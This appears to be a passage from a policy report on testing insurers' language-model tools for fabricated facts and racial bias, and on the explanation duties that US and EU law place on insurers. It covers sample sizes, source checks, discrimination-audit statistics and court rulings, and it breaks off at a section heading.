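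Validation that processes each file only once also misses the variation between runs that Dsouza and colleagues found. To find fabrications, someone has to compare the model's text with its sources in enough files for the errors to turn up.

### How many files to review

Suppose a share p of an insurer's files contains at least one fabrication and reviewers choose files at random. Each file has a probability of 1 − p of containing none, so the probability that n files all contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fabrication, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

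n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At p = 1%, the answer is 299 files. For small values of p, 3/p is a good approximation.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every fabrication in the files they open. If they recognise only half, p/2 replaces p and the required sample roughly doubles.

| Files with a fabrication | Files needed if reviewers spot all | Files needed if reviewers spot half |
|---|---|---|
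| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The insurer can estimate what share of fabrications its reviewers catch by planting known false statements in some of the summaries and counting how many they find. Without that figure, a clean result is hard to interpret, because finding no fabrications in 299 files suggests a rate below 1% only if the reviewers would have noticed them.

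Market conduct examiners often sample around 50 to 100 files for each type of claim or decision. If 1% of files contain a fabrication and examiners spot half the fabrications in the files they review, they have about a 39% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. If 0.1% of files contain one, the chance is about 5%. A clean examination is therefore weak evidence that a tool doesn't invent facts, though examiners were never meant to find every rare error.

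The traditional 7% benchmark for claims errors makes action even less likely. If a tool puts a fabrication into 4% of files and examiners catch every one, they would find more than seven such files in only about 5% of samples of 100. If they caught half, about one sample in a thousand would exceed the benchmark. Other mistakes in the files also count towards the benchmark, so the real chance of exceeding it would be somewhat higher.

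The insurer is much better placed to do this work. At half an hour per file, reviewing 598 files takes about 300 hours. A large insurer can easily spare that time, but a small one might struggle to repeat the review after every change of model or prompt. Measuring a rate takes more files than finding one example. The insurer needs roughly 1,500 files to estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point. It needs about 2,300 files from before an update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the update had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%.

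Reviewing denied claims first could help. If 5% of denials contain a fabrication, reviewing 59 files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Errors in these files are also the most likely to hurt a customer. The result would apply only to denials, and the insurer would still need to review some approved claims, because an invented injury can lower a payment without causing a denial.

A vendor may also report its error rate per statement rather than per summary. If 1% of a tool's statements are false and each summary contains 20 statements, about 18% of summaries contain at least one false statement (1 − 0.99²⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Errors may instead cluster in badly scanned files, in which case fewer summaries would contain errors, but those summaries would be much worse. An insurer that wants to know how many customers are affected should count the files that contain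 errors.

### Checking each statement against its source

The most direct test is to split the output into separate statements and look for evidence of each one in the file. Applied to the summary of the kitchen claim, it might produce the following results:

| Summary | File | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The joint was corroded | The plumber's report mentions corrosion | Supported |
| It had leaked for about three weeks | No document gives a duration | Fabricated |
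| The policy excludes leaks of 14 days or more | An endorsement removes the exclusion for hidden pipes | Misleading |
| No mention of when the owner found water | The owner found it that morning | Omitted |

The last two rows take the most work, because the reviewer has to search the rest of the file for the endorsement and for facts the summary leaves out.

This test works on real claims and needs no reference summary. Its main drawback is the time it takes, especially when a medical record runs to hundreds of pages. Reviewers also need a rule for inferences. If a remark about corrosion becomes "The plumber suspected a slow leak" in the summary, one reviewer may well accept it as a reasonable reading while another calls it an invention.

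### Planting false premises and removing evidence

An insurer can test many more files if it knows the right answers in advance. It could take a medical record with no earlier injury and ask the model to "summarise the treatment for the 2019 back injury". The correct answer is that the record contains no such injury, and any description of the treatment would be a fabrication. Adjusters can also ask about things that aren't in the file by mistake, for example when they confuse one claimant with another.

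A missing-evidence test is similar, but the tester removes the answer from the file. If the plumber's report is gone, the correct entry for its contents is "not available". For photographs, the tester could supply a blank image or a picture of an undamaged car. Such tests seem worthwhile because, in Hogale and colleagues' damage reports, the model described unsupported damage in most cases where it had no photograph.

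Each test case with missing evidence needs a matching case in which the evidence is present. Otherwise, a model that answers "not stated" every time would pass. The tester can generate thousands of pairs and score them with a program if the answers go into fixed fields.

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scoring method for driving. It tested three models, GPT-4o, a preview of GPT-4.5 and the open model LLaVA, on 1,000 daytime photographs of Boston traffic. Each model had to list the relevant vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights using only a fixed set of names, or return nothing if it detected none. A program then compared each list with human labels, allowing for synonyms.

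This format solves much of the problem with free text, because an extra car in the list is plainly an error. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also count missed objects as hallucinations, so an insurer copying the method would need to report invented and missed objects separately. The insurer could replace the traffic objects with car panels and types of damage, and include plenty of undamaged panels with reflections.

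The human labels need checking too. Earlier research had found inaccuracies in the dataset's labels, so two people labelled the photographs again. Each labelled half and then checked the other's work. They reported perfect agreement, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy if they could see each other's labels while checking. In an insurance test, a wrong label could make a model's correct report of a dent look like a fabrication.

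Planted cases do not give the fabrication rate in real claim files, and no amount of labelling changes that. If a model passes 299 false-premise questions without an error, the insurer can be fairly confident that it fails fewer than 1% of questions of that kind, but real files contain fewer obvious traps and more bad scans. A vendor that knows the test can also adjust its prompt to pass. Insurers would benefit from keeping some cases private and using source checks on real files to see whether the planted tests predict fabrication there.

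### Repeated runs and model judges

When nobody knows the right answer, an insurer can run the same file through a model several times and compare the answers. One such method, SelfCheckGPT, splits the first answer into sentences and asks a language model whether each of the other answers supports them. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues describe a later version for traffic images that removes the least consistent sentences from the first answer.

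Rerunning the tool and flagging statements that don't recur works best for fabrications that a model produces only occasionally. Suppose the tool fabricates a duration of "21 days" in 10% of runs, including the first. The chance that none of four further runs repeats it is about 66% (0.9⁴), so the check would often catch it. If the tool fabricates the same duration in 90% of runs, the check will almost never flag it.

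Another option is to give a second model the summary and the source file and have it flag unsupported statements. Running this model on every file is affordable, but its mistakes distort the results. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 20 statements each, and 100 of the 20,000 statements (0.5%) are fabricated. A model that catches 90% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of the other statements will flag 90 fabricated statements and 398 supported ones. The measured rate of unsupported statements will be 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate.

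If the insurer knows the share of fabrications the judge catches, s, and the share of supported statements it wrongly flags, f, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Here the correction gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 0.5%. But when fabrications are rare, a small error in f can change the result a lot. If the insurer estimated f at 2.3% instead of 2%, it would calculate a rate of about 0.16%. It can learn s and f only by having people label a sample large enough to measure both.

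The judge is more useful as a filter. In this example, people would check 488 flagged statements instead of 20,000, and would find 90 of the 100 fabrications if they made no mistakes. They should also check some unflagged statements, because the judge may share the first model's weaknesses. Dsouza and colleagues got so many false alarms from a general judge that they settled for comparing product names with a list.

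Mahawatta Dona and colleagues see checks by a judge during use as a complement to testing against human labels before release. That seems right for insurers too. Before launch, an insurer could set aside a few hundred labelled files and use them to test both the tool and its judge. The judge could then monitor live claims while people continue to review a random sample.

### What regulators could ask for

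None of these insurance texts specifically requires insurers to test for fabrication by checking output against sources, planting false premises, using cases with missing evidence or repeating runs. Connecticut's suggestion to compare output with expert review comes closest, but experts who score summaries for general quality may never open the files being summarized.

There are good reasons not to set a single maximum rate in law. An invented deductible can matter more than ten wrong dates, and a limit of 1% of statements is very different from a limit of 1% of files. If no tool could meet the limit, insurers might go back to manual summaries, which also contain mistakes. Requiring insurers to measure fabrication separately would avoid most of these problems. They would report how many files had been checked by people against their sources, how many of those files contained unsupported statements,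 and how many planted errors the reviewers had found.

Even without such a duty, examiners can request these figures from any insurer that uses a language model on claim files, because the NAIC draft already allows them to ask about the scope and method of testing. In Europe, EIOPA plans to analyze specific AI systems in more detail and may issue further guidance, which could recommend the same figures to national supervisors.

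## Audits for discrimination

An audit for discrimination compares groups of customers, for example by checking whether an insurer refuses more Black applicants than white ones, or charges them more for the same cover. Such an audit can detect a tool that harms one group more than another, but it will miss one that invents facts equally often about everyone. Accuracy tests can detect invented facts because they compare a model's statements with the documents behind them.

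### What US insurance law forbids

Insurers make money by telling good risks from bad ones, so state laws let them treat people differently but forbid *unfair* discrimination, which traditionally means giving different prices or terms to people who present essentially the same risk. Many states also ban the use of particular characteristics, such as race, religion or national origin, though the list varies by state and type of insurance.

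Suppose drivers with low credit scores cost an insurer 20% more in claims, and it charges them 20% more. This is fair under the traditional definition, even if Black drivers have low scores more often, because the price matches the risk. Under disparate-impact law, however, a plaintiff can challenge a neutral practice by showing that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The company must then justify the practice, and it can still lose if a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose. Federal law allows these claims in housing, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, but state insurance law generally doesn't allow them.

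If an insurer treated one of two identical workshops worse because a model wrongly reported that it had a lacquer booth, that would be unfair under the traditional definition too, regardless of the owners' race.

The federal standard may soon be harder to use. In January, the US housing department proposed rescinding its regulations on disparate impact (HUD, 2026). *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would then have to decide, without the agency's framework, when such claims can succeed. The repeal would not overturn the 2015 ruling. According to NFHA (2026), a fair housing organisation, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September stating that civil rights protections remain enforceable, while the administration was still moving to eliminate the standard.

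### Huskey v. State Farm

A case in Illinois is testing whether disparate-impact law reaches the software that insurers use on claims. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, sued State Farm in December 2022. They allege that its program for predicting fraud made Black customers go through more steps than white ones. They attribute this disparity to "algorithmic decision-making tools" and do not allege deliberate racism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2023). According to Cole and colleagues, the complaint also contrasts the handling of one plaintiff's claim with that of a white neighbour who had similar roof damage.

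Bailey's *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* describes a 2021 YouGov survey of roughly 800 Black and white homeowners insured by State Farm. The survey found large racial differences in how long payment took, how much paperwork the company asked for and how often customers had to deal with its staff. It relied on customers' memories and can't show what caused the differences.

In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the claims under the Fair Housing Act but let a third proceed. She found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She also rejected State Farm's argument that the McCarran-Ferguson Act barred the case, although that ruling could change as the case develops.

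The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2024 a magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to tools that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones, and left data on the whole class of customers for a second phase. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs did not know whether any such tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the discovery the plaintiffs wanted. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, discovery was still under way on 19 February 2026, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

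More than three years of litigation had produced no finding on whether State Farm's software discriminates. If a language model had been inventing discrepancies more often in Black homeowners' claims, the delays would show up in a survey, but the invented sentences would be in individual claim files, which the plaintiffs are not close to obtaining.

### Colorado's law and regulation

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, brings insurance law closer to a disparate impact standard. It covers external consumer data, and algorithms and predictive models that use such data. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of these correlates with a protected characteristic and leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, beyond what the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, can reasonably explain. ThinkAdvisor's *What Colorado's New Data Regulations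 Could Mean for Insurers, Agents* (2023) noted that this departs from the historical meaning of unfair discrimination. If customers with low credit scores have 20% higher claims costs, a 20% surcharge would probably be allowed, but a 40% surcharge might not be.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out the detailed duties. The original 2023 version applied to life insurers. Since 15 October 2025 the regulation has also covered private car insurance and health benefit plans. It does not cover home or commercial property insurance, so it would not apply to the kitchen claim or the furniture workshop.

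External consumer data includes credit scores, purchasing habits, court records, social media habits and data from devices in a customer's car. For health plans, the definition excludes medical records. A health insurer whose language model uses only those records therefore falls outside the framework, even if the model reports an injury that isn't in them. A photograph of a dented door that the customer sent in probably isn't external data either. The regulation was clearly written for pricing and scoring models.

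Insurers within its scope must have a governance framework that the board or one of its committees oversees. They must keep a version-controlled inventory of their data sources and models, explain material changes to the inventory, monitor models for drift and review the whole framework every year. They remain responsible for products they buy from vendors. The statute protects people on grounds that include religion, sex and disability, but the framework only has to cover unfair discrimination by race.

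| Report | Life insurers | Car and health insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards compliance | 1 June 2024 | 1 December 2025 |
| First annual compliance report | 1 December 2024 | 1 July 2026 |

The annual report can be no longer than ten pages, and an officer must sign it to attest that the company complies. A company that can't attest to this must submit a corrective action plan. The page limit leaves little room to show how a model performed on individual cases, though it is enough to describe procedures.

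The regulation leaves the statistical test to separate requirements from the Division. A draft from September 2023 would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums by race. A statistically significant gap in approvals of at least five percentage points would have led to a closer look at individual variables. It is unclear whether the Division has since settled on a test for life insurance or for the two newer lines. Without one, an insurer can truthfully attest that it has a framework for detecting discrimination while deciding for itself how rigorously to test.

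Connecticut insurers used to certify that they would provide all data used to build their models on request. According to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024), the state replaced this in February 2024 with a certification about the insurer's AI programme. The new certification does not explicitly mention the underlying data, which an auditor looking for proxies for protected characteristics needs much more than a description of the programme.

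### New York's three steps

New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter applies to underwriting and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*), but not to claims. Within underwriting and pricing, it is broader than Colorado's regulation because it covers AI systems as well as external data, and protected classes beyond race. It would probably apply to a language-model agent that recommends declining an applicant.

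Insurers should be able to show that external data does not act as a proxy for a protected class in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination. Alston & Bird (2024) describe a mandatory three-step assessment that the insurer must document. The insurer first checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similar customers. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and must change the system if there is none. If there is one, the insurer must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would meet its business needs. Insurers should do this assessment before they start using a system, regularly afterwards, and when they make material changes to it.

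The third step could be quite useful against fabrication. An insurer might find that a tool that fills a field only with words quoted from the application works as well as one that infers missing facts, and produces a smaller gap between groups. But an insurer that finds no disproportionate effect can stop after the first step, so if the tool harms every group alike, the insurer never looks for such an alternative. The second step can also miss fabrication, because "no sprinklers" is a legitimate reason to charge more for a workshop, and an insurer that takes that reason from its own database will not notice that the model made it up.

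### The EU's fundamental-rights assessment

The AI Act contains no comparable statistical test. For high-risk life and health insurance systems, Article 27 requires a written assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how it will provide human oversight and handle complaints, and report the results to the national authority.

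An insurer could list invented medical facts as a risk of harm and say how its staff will look for them, but the article does not require it to count them or to compare approval rates. The duty to carry out the assessment starts in December 2027, with the other high-risk rules. Because the assessment is done before first use, it relies on forecasts of what might go wrong, but the insurer must update it when the relevant facts change.

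### From names to a ratio

US insurers rarely ask applicants for their race, so an auditor usually has to estimate it. The standard method combines the surname with the address. If s is the surname and g the area, the probability that a person belongs to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′),

where P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(g | r) is the share of the group who live in that area, and the sum runs over all groups. A later version adds first names. With two groups for simplicity, suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

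The auditor can then count this applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. If pᵢ is each applicant's probability of belonging to a group, and aᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal,

approval rate for the group = Σ pᵢaᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

The adverse impact ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Many auditors treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, a convention known as the four-fifths test. The test comes from 1978 US employment guidelines, and insurance law has no general rule that 0.8 is good enough.

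### Two tools that pass

Suppose an insurer would correctly approve 90% of applicants in each of two equally large groups. It then adopts a language model that sometimes invents a reason for refusal, such as an old injury, but never invents a reason for approval.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio, B to A | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fabrication | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | None |
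| First tool | 87% | 87% | 1.00 | 3 in 100 in each group |
| Second tool | 88% | 84% | 0.95 | 2 in 100 in A, 6 in 100 in B |

With the first tool, the ratio stays at 1, so the audit shows no problem, although 3 in 100 applicants lose cover because of false information the model generated. Nearly a quarter of refusals (3 of 13) are wrong. A bigger sample would only make the auditor more confident that the groups are equal.

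The second tool does discriminate. It wrongly refuses members of group B three times as often as members of group A, yet it passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.95 because the large number of correct approvals in both groups hides the difference. If group A's approval rate stayed at 90%, group B's could drop to 72% before the ratio reached 0.8, and the tool would then be wrongly refusing 18 in every 100 members of group B.

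Other ways of reading the same numbers are more sensitive. Refusals are 12% in one group and 16% in the other, a ratio of 1.33. A significance test compares the gap with what chance would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, p is the rate for everyone, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Values above about 1.96 are significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 applicants in each group z is about 2.6, so the test would flag the second tool. With 200 in each it is about 1.2, and the tool would pass. The five-point threshold in Colorado's 2023 draft would have let it through at any size, because the gap is four points. New York's first step could go either way, depending on which measure the insurer chose.

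Even an audit that flags the second tool shows the insurer only that group B does worse, not why.

### Controlling for permitted factors

A raw gap in prices may reflect real differences in risk, so auditors usually adjust for the factors that insurers may use. They fit a regression such as

price = a + b × group + c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ + remainder,

where "group" is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for others, and the x's are permitted factors such as age or driving record. The number b is then the average price difference between people who are alike in those factors.

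In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) ran discrimination audits on premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois, and every insurer failed. Drivers in minority zip codes would pay $34 to $158 more a year than those in white zip codes with comparable risk. Huang and Hooker compared areas rather than individual drivers and used estimates in place of recorded race, so they present the results as an illustration of the method rather than a judgment of any company.

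The paper's main point is that the usual margins of error are wrong. A pricing program returns the same price for the same profile every time, so the part of the price that the regression doesn't explain mostly shows where the regression is too simple. The textbook formula treats that part as random noise. Correcting for this changed the standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction.

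The effect was larger in the test for proxies. An auditor fits the regression without race, then again with it, and looks at how far the other coefficients move. If the extra charge for a low credit score falls from $100 to $70 once race is in the regression, some of that charge was probably standing in for race. The uncertainty of the shift is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = Var(b₁) + Var(b₂) − 2Cov(b₁, b₂).

Standard practice omits the last term, which treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, and makes the shift look less certain than it is. The standard formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the term included, all 34 had a statistically significant shift, and for 16 the shift was also large enough to count as a violation under the paper's threshold.

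Huang and Hooker also want the insurer to prove that any gap is smaller than a fixed tolerance. At present an insurer can pass because its sample is too small to reveal a gap, which is also the problem with a clean review of 50 claim files. Under their rule, the verdict in that case would be "insufficient information", which seems right. However, their corrections assume that the program always returns the same price for the same profile. If a language-model agent sets different deductibles on different runs, an auditor would also have to run each profile several times.

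Fabricated facts can also distort an audit if they become control variables. Suppose an insurer offers $10,000 for a certain injury, or $5,000 if the claimant had a prior injury to the same part of the body. None of the claimants had one, but the summary tool adds a false prior injury to the records of 2% of group A and 6% of group B. The average offer is $9,900 in group A and $9,700 in group B. If the auditor controls for "prior injury", the $200 gap disappears, because everyone with the same entry in that field received the same offer. The auditor has then treated the model's error as a legitimate difference between the groups. Auditors could avoid this by taking control variables from the original documents, at least for a sample, instead of from fields that a model filled in.

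### How far to trust inferred race

Insurers object that estimated race is too unreliable to support a finding of discrimination. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, people change their names when they marry, and an address is weak evidence of race in a mixed neighbourhood. Insurers can't easily replace these estimates with actual data on race, because regulators restrict its use. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that insurers often have no access to protected attributes when they build a pricing model.

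In effect, regulators accept that estimates of race may be wrong for individuals, because an audit needs only group averages. Colorado's draft told life insurers to estimate race, and New York accepts inference by established statistical methods. Asking every applicant would be more accurate, but many would decline to answer, and some would suspect that the answer affected their price.

Errors in the estimates can make the measured gap too large or too small. Suppose group B in the second case is Black and group A is white, and the auditor assigns each applicant to the more likely group. If 20% of those labelled Black are really white and 5% of those labelled white are really Black, the measured approval rates are 84.8% and 87.8%. The gap shrinks from four points to three. Because these errors hide some of the discrimination, an insurer has little reason to object to them.

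Estimates of race can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose an insurer serves two areas of equal size, one 80% Black with an approval rate of 80%, the other 80% white with an approval rate of 90%, and treats everyone within each area alike. The true approval rates are 82% for Black applicants and 88% for white applicants, a gap of six points, but an auditor who labels people by the majority in their area will report a gap of ten. Using the probabilities, as in the formula above, would give the correct gap in this example. Huang and Hooker cite related work in which estimated race distorts the measured disparity itself, a problem that their own corrections don't remove.

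The insurers' objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt a close result at a small company, but a fairly weak argument against testing at all. An audit that uses estimated race is good enough for deciding where to look next. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* studies another approach, in which a trusted third party holds people's protected attributes with noise deliberately added.

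### Experiments on language models

There is very little public evidence about bias in language models that do insurance work. There seems to be no published estimate of how much a person's race changes such a model's decision on a claim or an application. The closest experiments are one on insurance pricing and one on how race affects models' decisions in general.

In *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026) turned each policyholder's record in French car insurance data into a short text description, which a language model converted into a list of numbers. A generalized linear model (GLM) then used those numbers to predict how often the person would claim. This method predicted claims better than a conventional GLM, especially when there was little training data. Because the language model generates no text, it can't introduce made-up facts,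 and the same description always leads to the same prediction.

A foundation model can still respond to information it should ignore. When Blier-Wong and Kusmenko added a field that wasn't part of the standard description, the prediction changed, whatever the field was. This complicates any test for bias. If adding a customer's religion changes the price, that doesn't establish prejudice, because adding an irrelevant field would also have changed it. They sensibly recommend strict control over the wording of the description. That isn't possible with claim files, which contain names, addresses and stray remarks throughout.

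*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on decisions and summaries across nine subject areas. When the models had to choose between people, they consistently favoured women, younger people and people with African-American backgrounds, with particularly large effects in finance. Their summaries were relatively unbiased. Instructions to avoid bias worked much better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and the results don't show what a current model would do with an insurance application. They do suggest that auditors should check for disparities both for and against any group, and that a model can behave differently when it recommends a decision than when it summarises a file.

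The finding on summaries is mildly reassuring about the tools insurers use most, though it concerns bias, not the accuracy of the summaries.

An insurer could get better evidence from its own files. It could take real applications, change only the name and address, run each version several times, and have reviewers count wrongful refusals and unsupported statements separately. Some copies should have an irrelevant change instead, to show how much the output varies anyway. If the model fabricates something in 2% of one group's files and 6% of the other's, roughly 375 files per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

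## Explanations and reasons given to customers

Homeowners can learn why an insurer denied their claim from a letter giving reasons, but not from a discrimination audit. The customer is often best placed to spot a false reason, having been there when the damage happened. US and EU rules entitle many customers to some kind of explanation, but few of those rules state clearly that the explanation must be true.

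### Three duties under one name

The rules use "explanation" for three different things. The kitchen claim shows how little they overlap:

| Duty | What the insurer might provide | Contains the invented three weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the customer about AI | "We used automated tools to review your claim." | No |
| Give reasons for the decision | "Your leak lasted three weeks, and the policy excludes leaks of 14 days or more." | Yes |
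| Show a regulator how the system works | A description of the model, the document search and the tests | No |

An insurer could disclose its use of AI honestly, describe the system accurately to its regulator, and still send a homeowner a false reason for its decision.

In its Opinion, EIOPA expects European insurers to make sure customers know when they are interacting with an AI system. If a decision materially affects them, customers can ask how AI influenced it and should get an answer in plain language. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works. The Opinion guides supervisors, so it gives customers no right of their own.

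EIOPA's allowance for image and text systems that insurers can't fully explain is realistic. But a person can check whether a plumber's report mentions three weeks without understanding how the model works.

### Reasons under US law

Under the NAIC's model act on claims, it is an unfair practice for an insurer not to promptly give a "reasonable and accurate explanation" of a denial or compromise offer, according to Claims Journal (2011). Most states have adopted the act, but they can change its wording. *Section 790.03* of the California Insurance Code (2011) requires a "reasonable explanation" but omits the word "accurate".

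California's regulations are more demanding. An insurer that denies a customer's claim must do so in writing, give the "factual and legal bases" for each reason, and explain how any exclusion applies, according to the regulatory text in Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Know the Regs to Use the Regs*. This requirement covers claims on the customer's own policy. The woman with the invented 2019 back injury was claiming from another driver's insurer, so she could not rely on it.

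Only the state's insurance commissioner can enforce the California statute. Homeowners can't sue for a breach of it, but they can use a breach of the regulations as evidence in a bad-faith lawsuit, as ALFA International's *California 2024 Insurance Compendium* (2024) explains.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an insurer refuses an applicant personal cover, or charges more for it, because of a report from a credit bureau or similar agency. The insurer must name the agency and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says this duty applies even if the report played only a small part in the decision.

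The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The Act does not generally require the insurer to give those reasons, although some state laws do. In Arizona, an insurer that relies on a credit-based insurance score must describe the four factors that contributed most to the adverse decision (Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions, 2025). An Arkansas statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Adverse action notification* rules out general phrases such as "poor credit history".

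State laws that require insurers to give specific reasons can help applicants catch facts that a language model has fabricated. Suppose a model reads a credit report that lists only one late payment but records a bankruptcy in the insurer's file. The applicant orders the report, finds it correct and has nothing to dispute with the credit agency. The notice required by federal law does not have to mention the bankruptcy. If state law requires the insurer to give the bankruptcy as a reason, the applicant can check the report and see that the insurer made a mistake.

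New York's 2024 circular goes further for underwriting and pricing. It builds on a 2019 letter about life insurers' use of external data, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains. Insurers should tell a customer whether they use AI and whether they use data about the customer from outside vendors. They should also say that the customer can ask which data led to the decision. The reasons for an adverse decision should include the specific source of the information. Inadequate disclosure may count as an unfair trade practice, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2024).

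Naming the source is the most useful of these requirements. If the insurer writes "Your building has no sprinklers, according to page 3 of your broker's survey," the applicant can look up that page instead of guessing where the insurer got the idea.

### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any individual whose personal data a company uses, including someone who claims from another person's insurer. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make them in some cases, such as when a contract requires it, but the individual can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

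An insurer might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the model proposes. A ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes that harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

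The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU 2023) held that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it produced a credit score, because lenders relied heavily on the score and almost always refused applicants with a low one. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have made no decision, and the lender could not explain it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Insurers that buy software from vendors could easily end up in the lender's position.

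A vendor's fraud score that nearly always leads to a refusal looks similar enough for the ruling to apply. It is less certain that the ruling covers a denial proposed by a language model. If adjusters approve 99% of the proposals, there is a good argument that the model is making the decisions. But the case concerned a probability that one company sent to another, and a court might treat text differently when an insurer's own software writes it for the insurer's staff. A summary that proposes no decision resembles the case still less, even if a false statement in it determines the outcome.

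### Dun & Bradstreet and the process actually applied

The second ruling is more relevant to the problem of false reasons. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

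In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit Dun & Bradstreet had profiled was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why her actual profile differed from the one it had shown her.

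Where an insurer must give the actual reasons for a decision, a plausible account is not enough if the insurer reached the decision some other way. This matters a great deal when the insurer uses a language model.

The company also relied on trade secrecy. The judges required it to give any material it claimed was secret to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests. Austria could not keep a general rule that excluded access whenever a trade secret was involved.

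Under the ruling, the insurer in the kitchen claim could write that its software had taken a leak duration of 21 days from the plumber's report and compared it with the policy's 14-day limit. It would not have to explain the model's billions of parameters. This short, clear explanation would describe the process accurately and lead the homeowner straight to the error.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

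The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by high-risk systems. Under the wording quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the person can ask the company using the system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

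The right in Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they are not fully automated. If an underwriter refuses a health insurance applicant after reading a model's assessment, the applicant could use Article 86 even where the GDPR right does not apply. Covering such cases is its main purpose, since it applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. For this reason, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reads it as secondary to the GDPR.

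In insurance, the EU AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the high-risk uses in life and health cover, not to claims. Its starting date is uncertain. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027. Insurers could argue that nobody can use the right until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

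*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. That is the right aim, but an insurer can list "history of back injury" among the main elements of a decision, and the article does not specifically require it to attach the page that supposedly records that history.

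### Reasons from a predictive model

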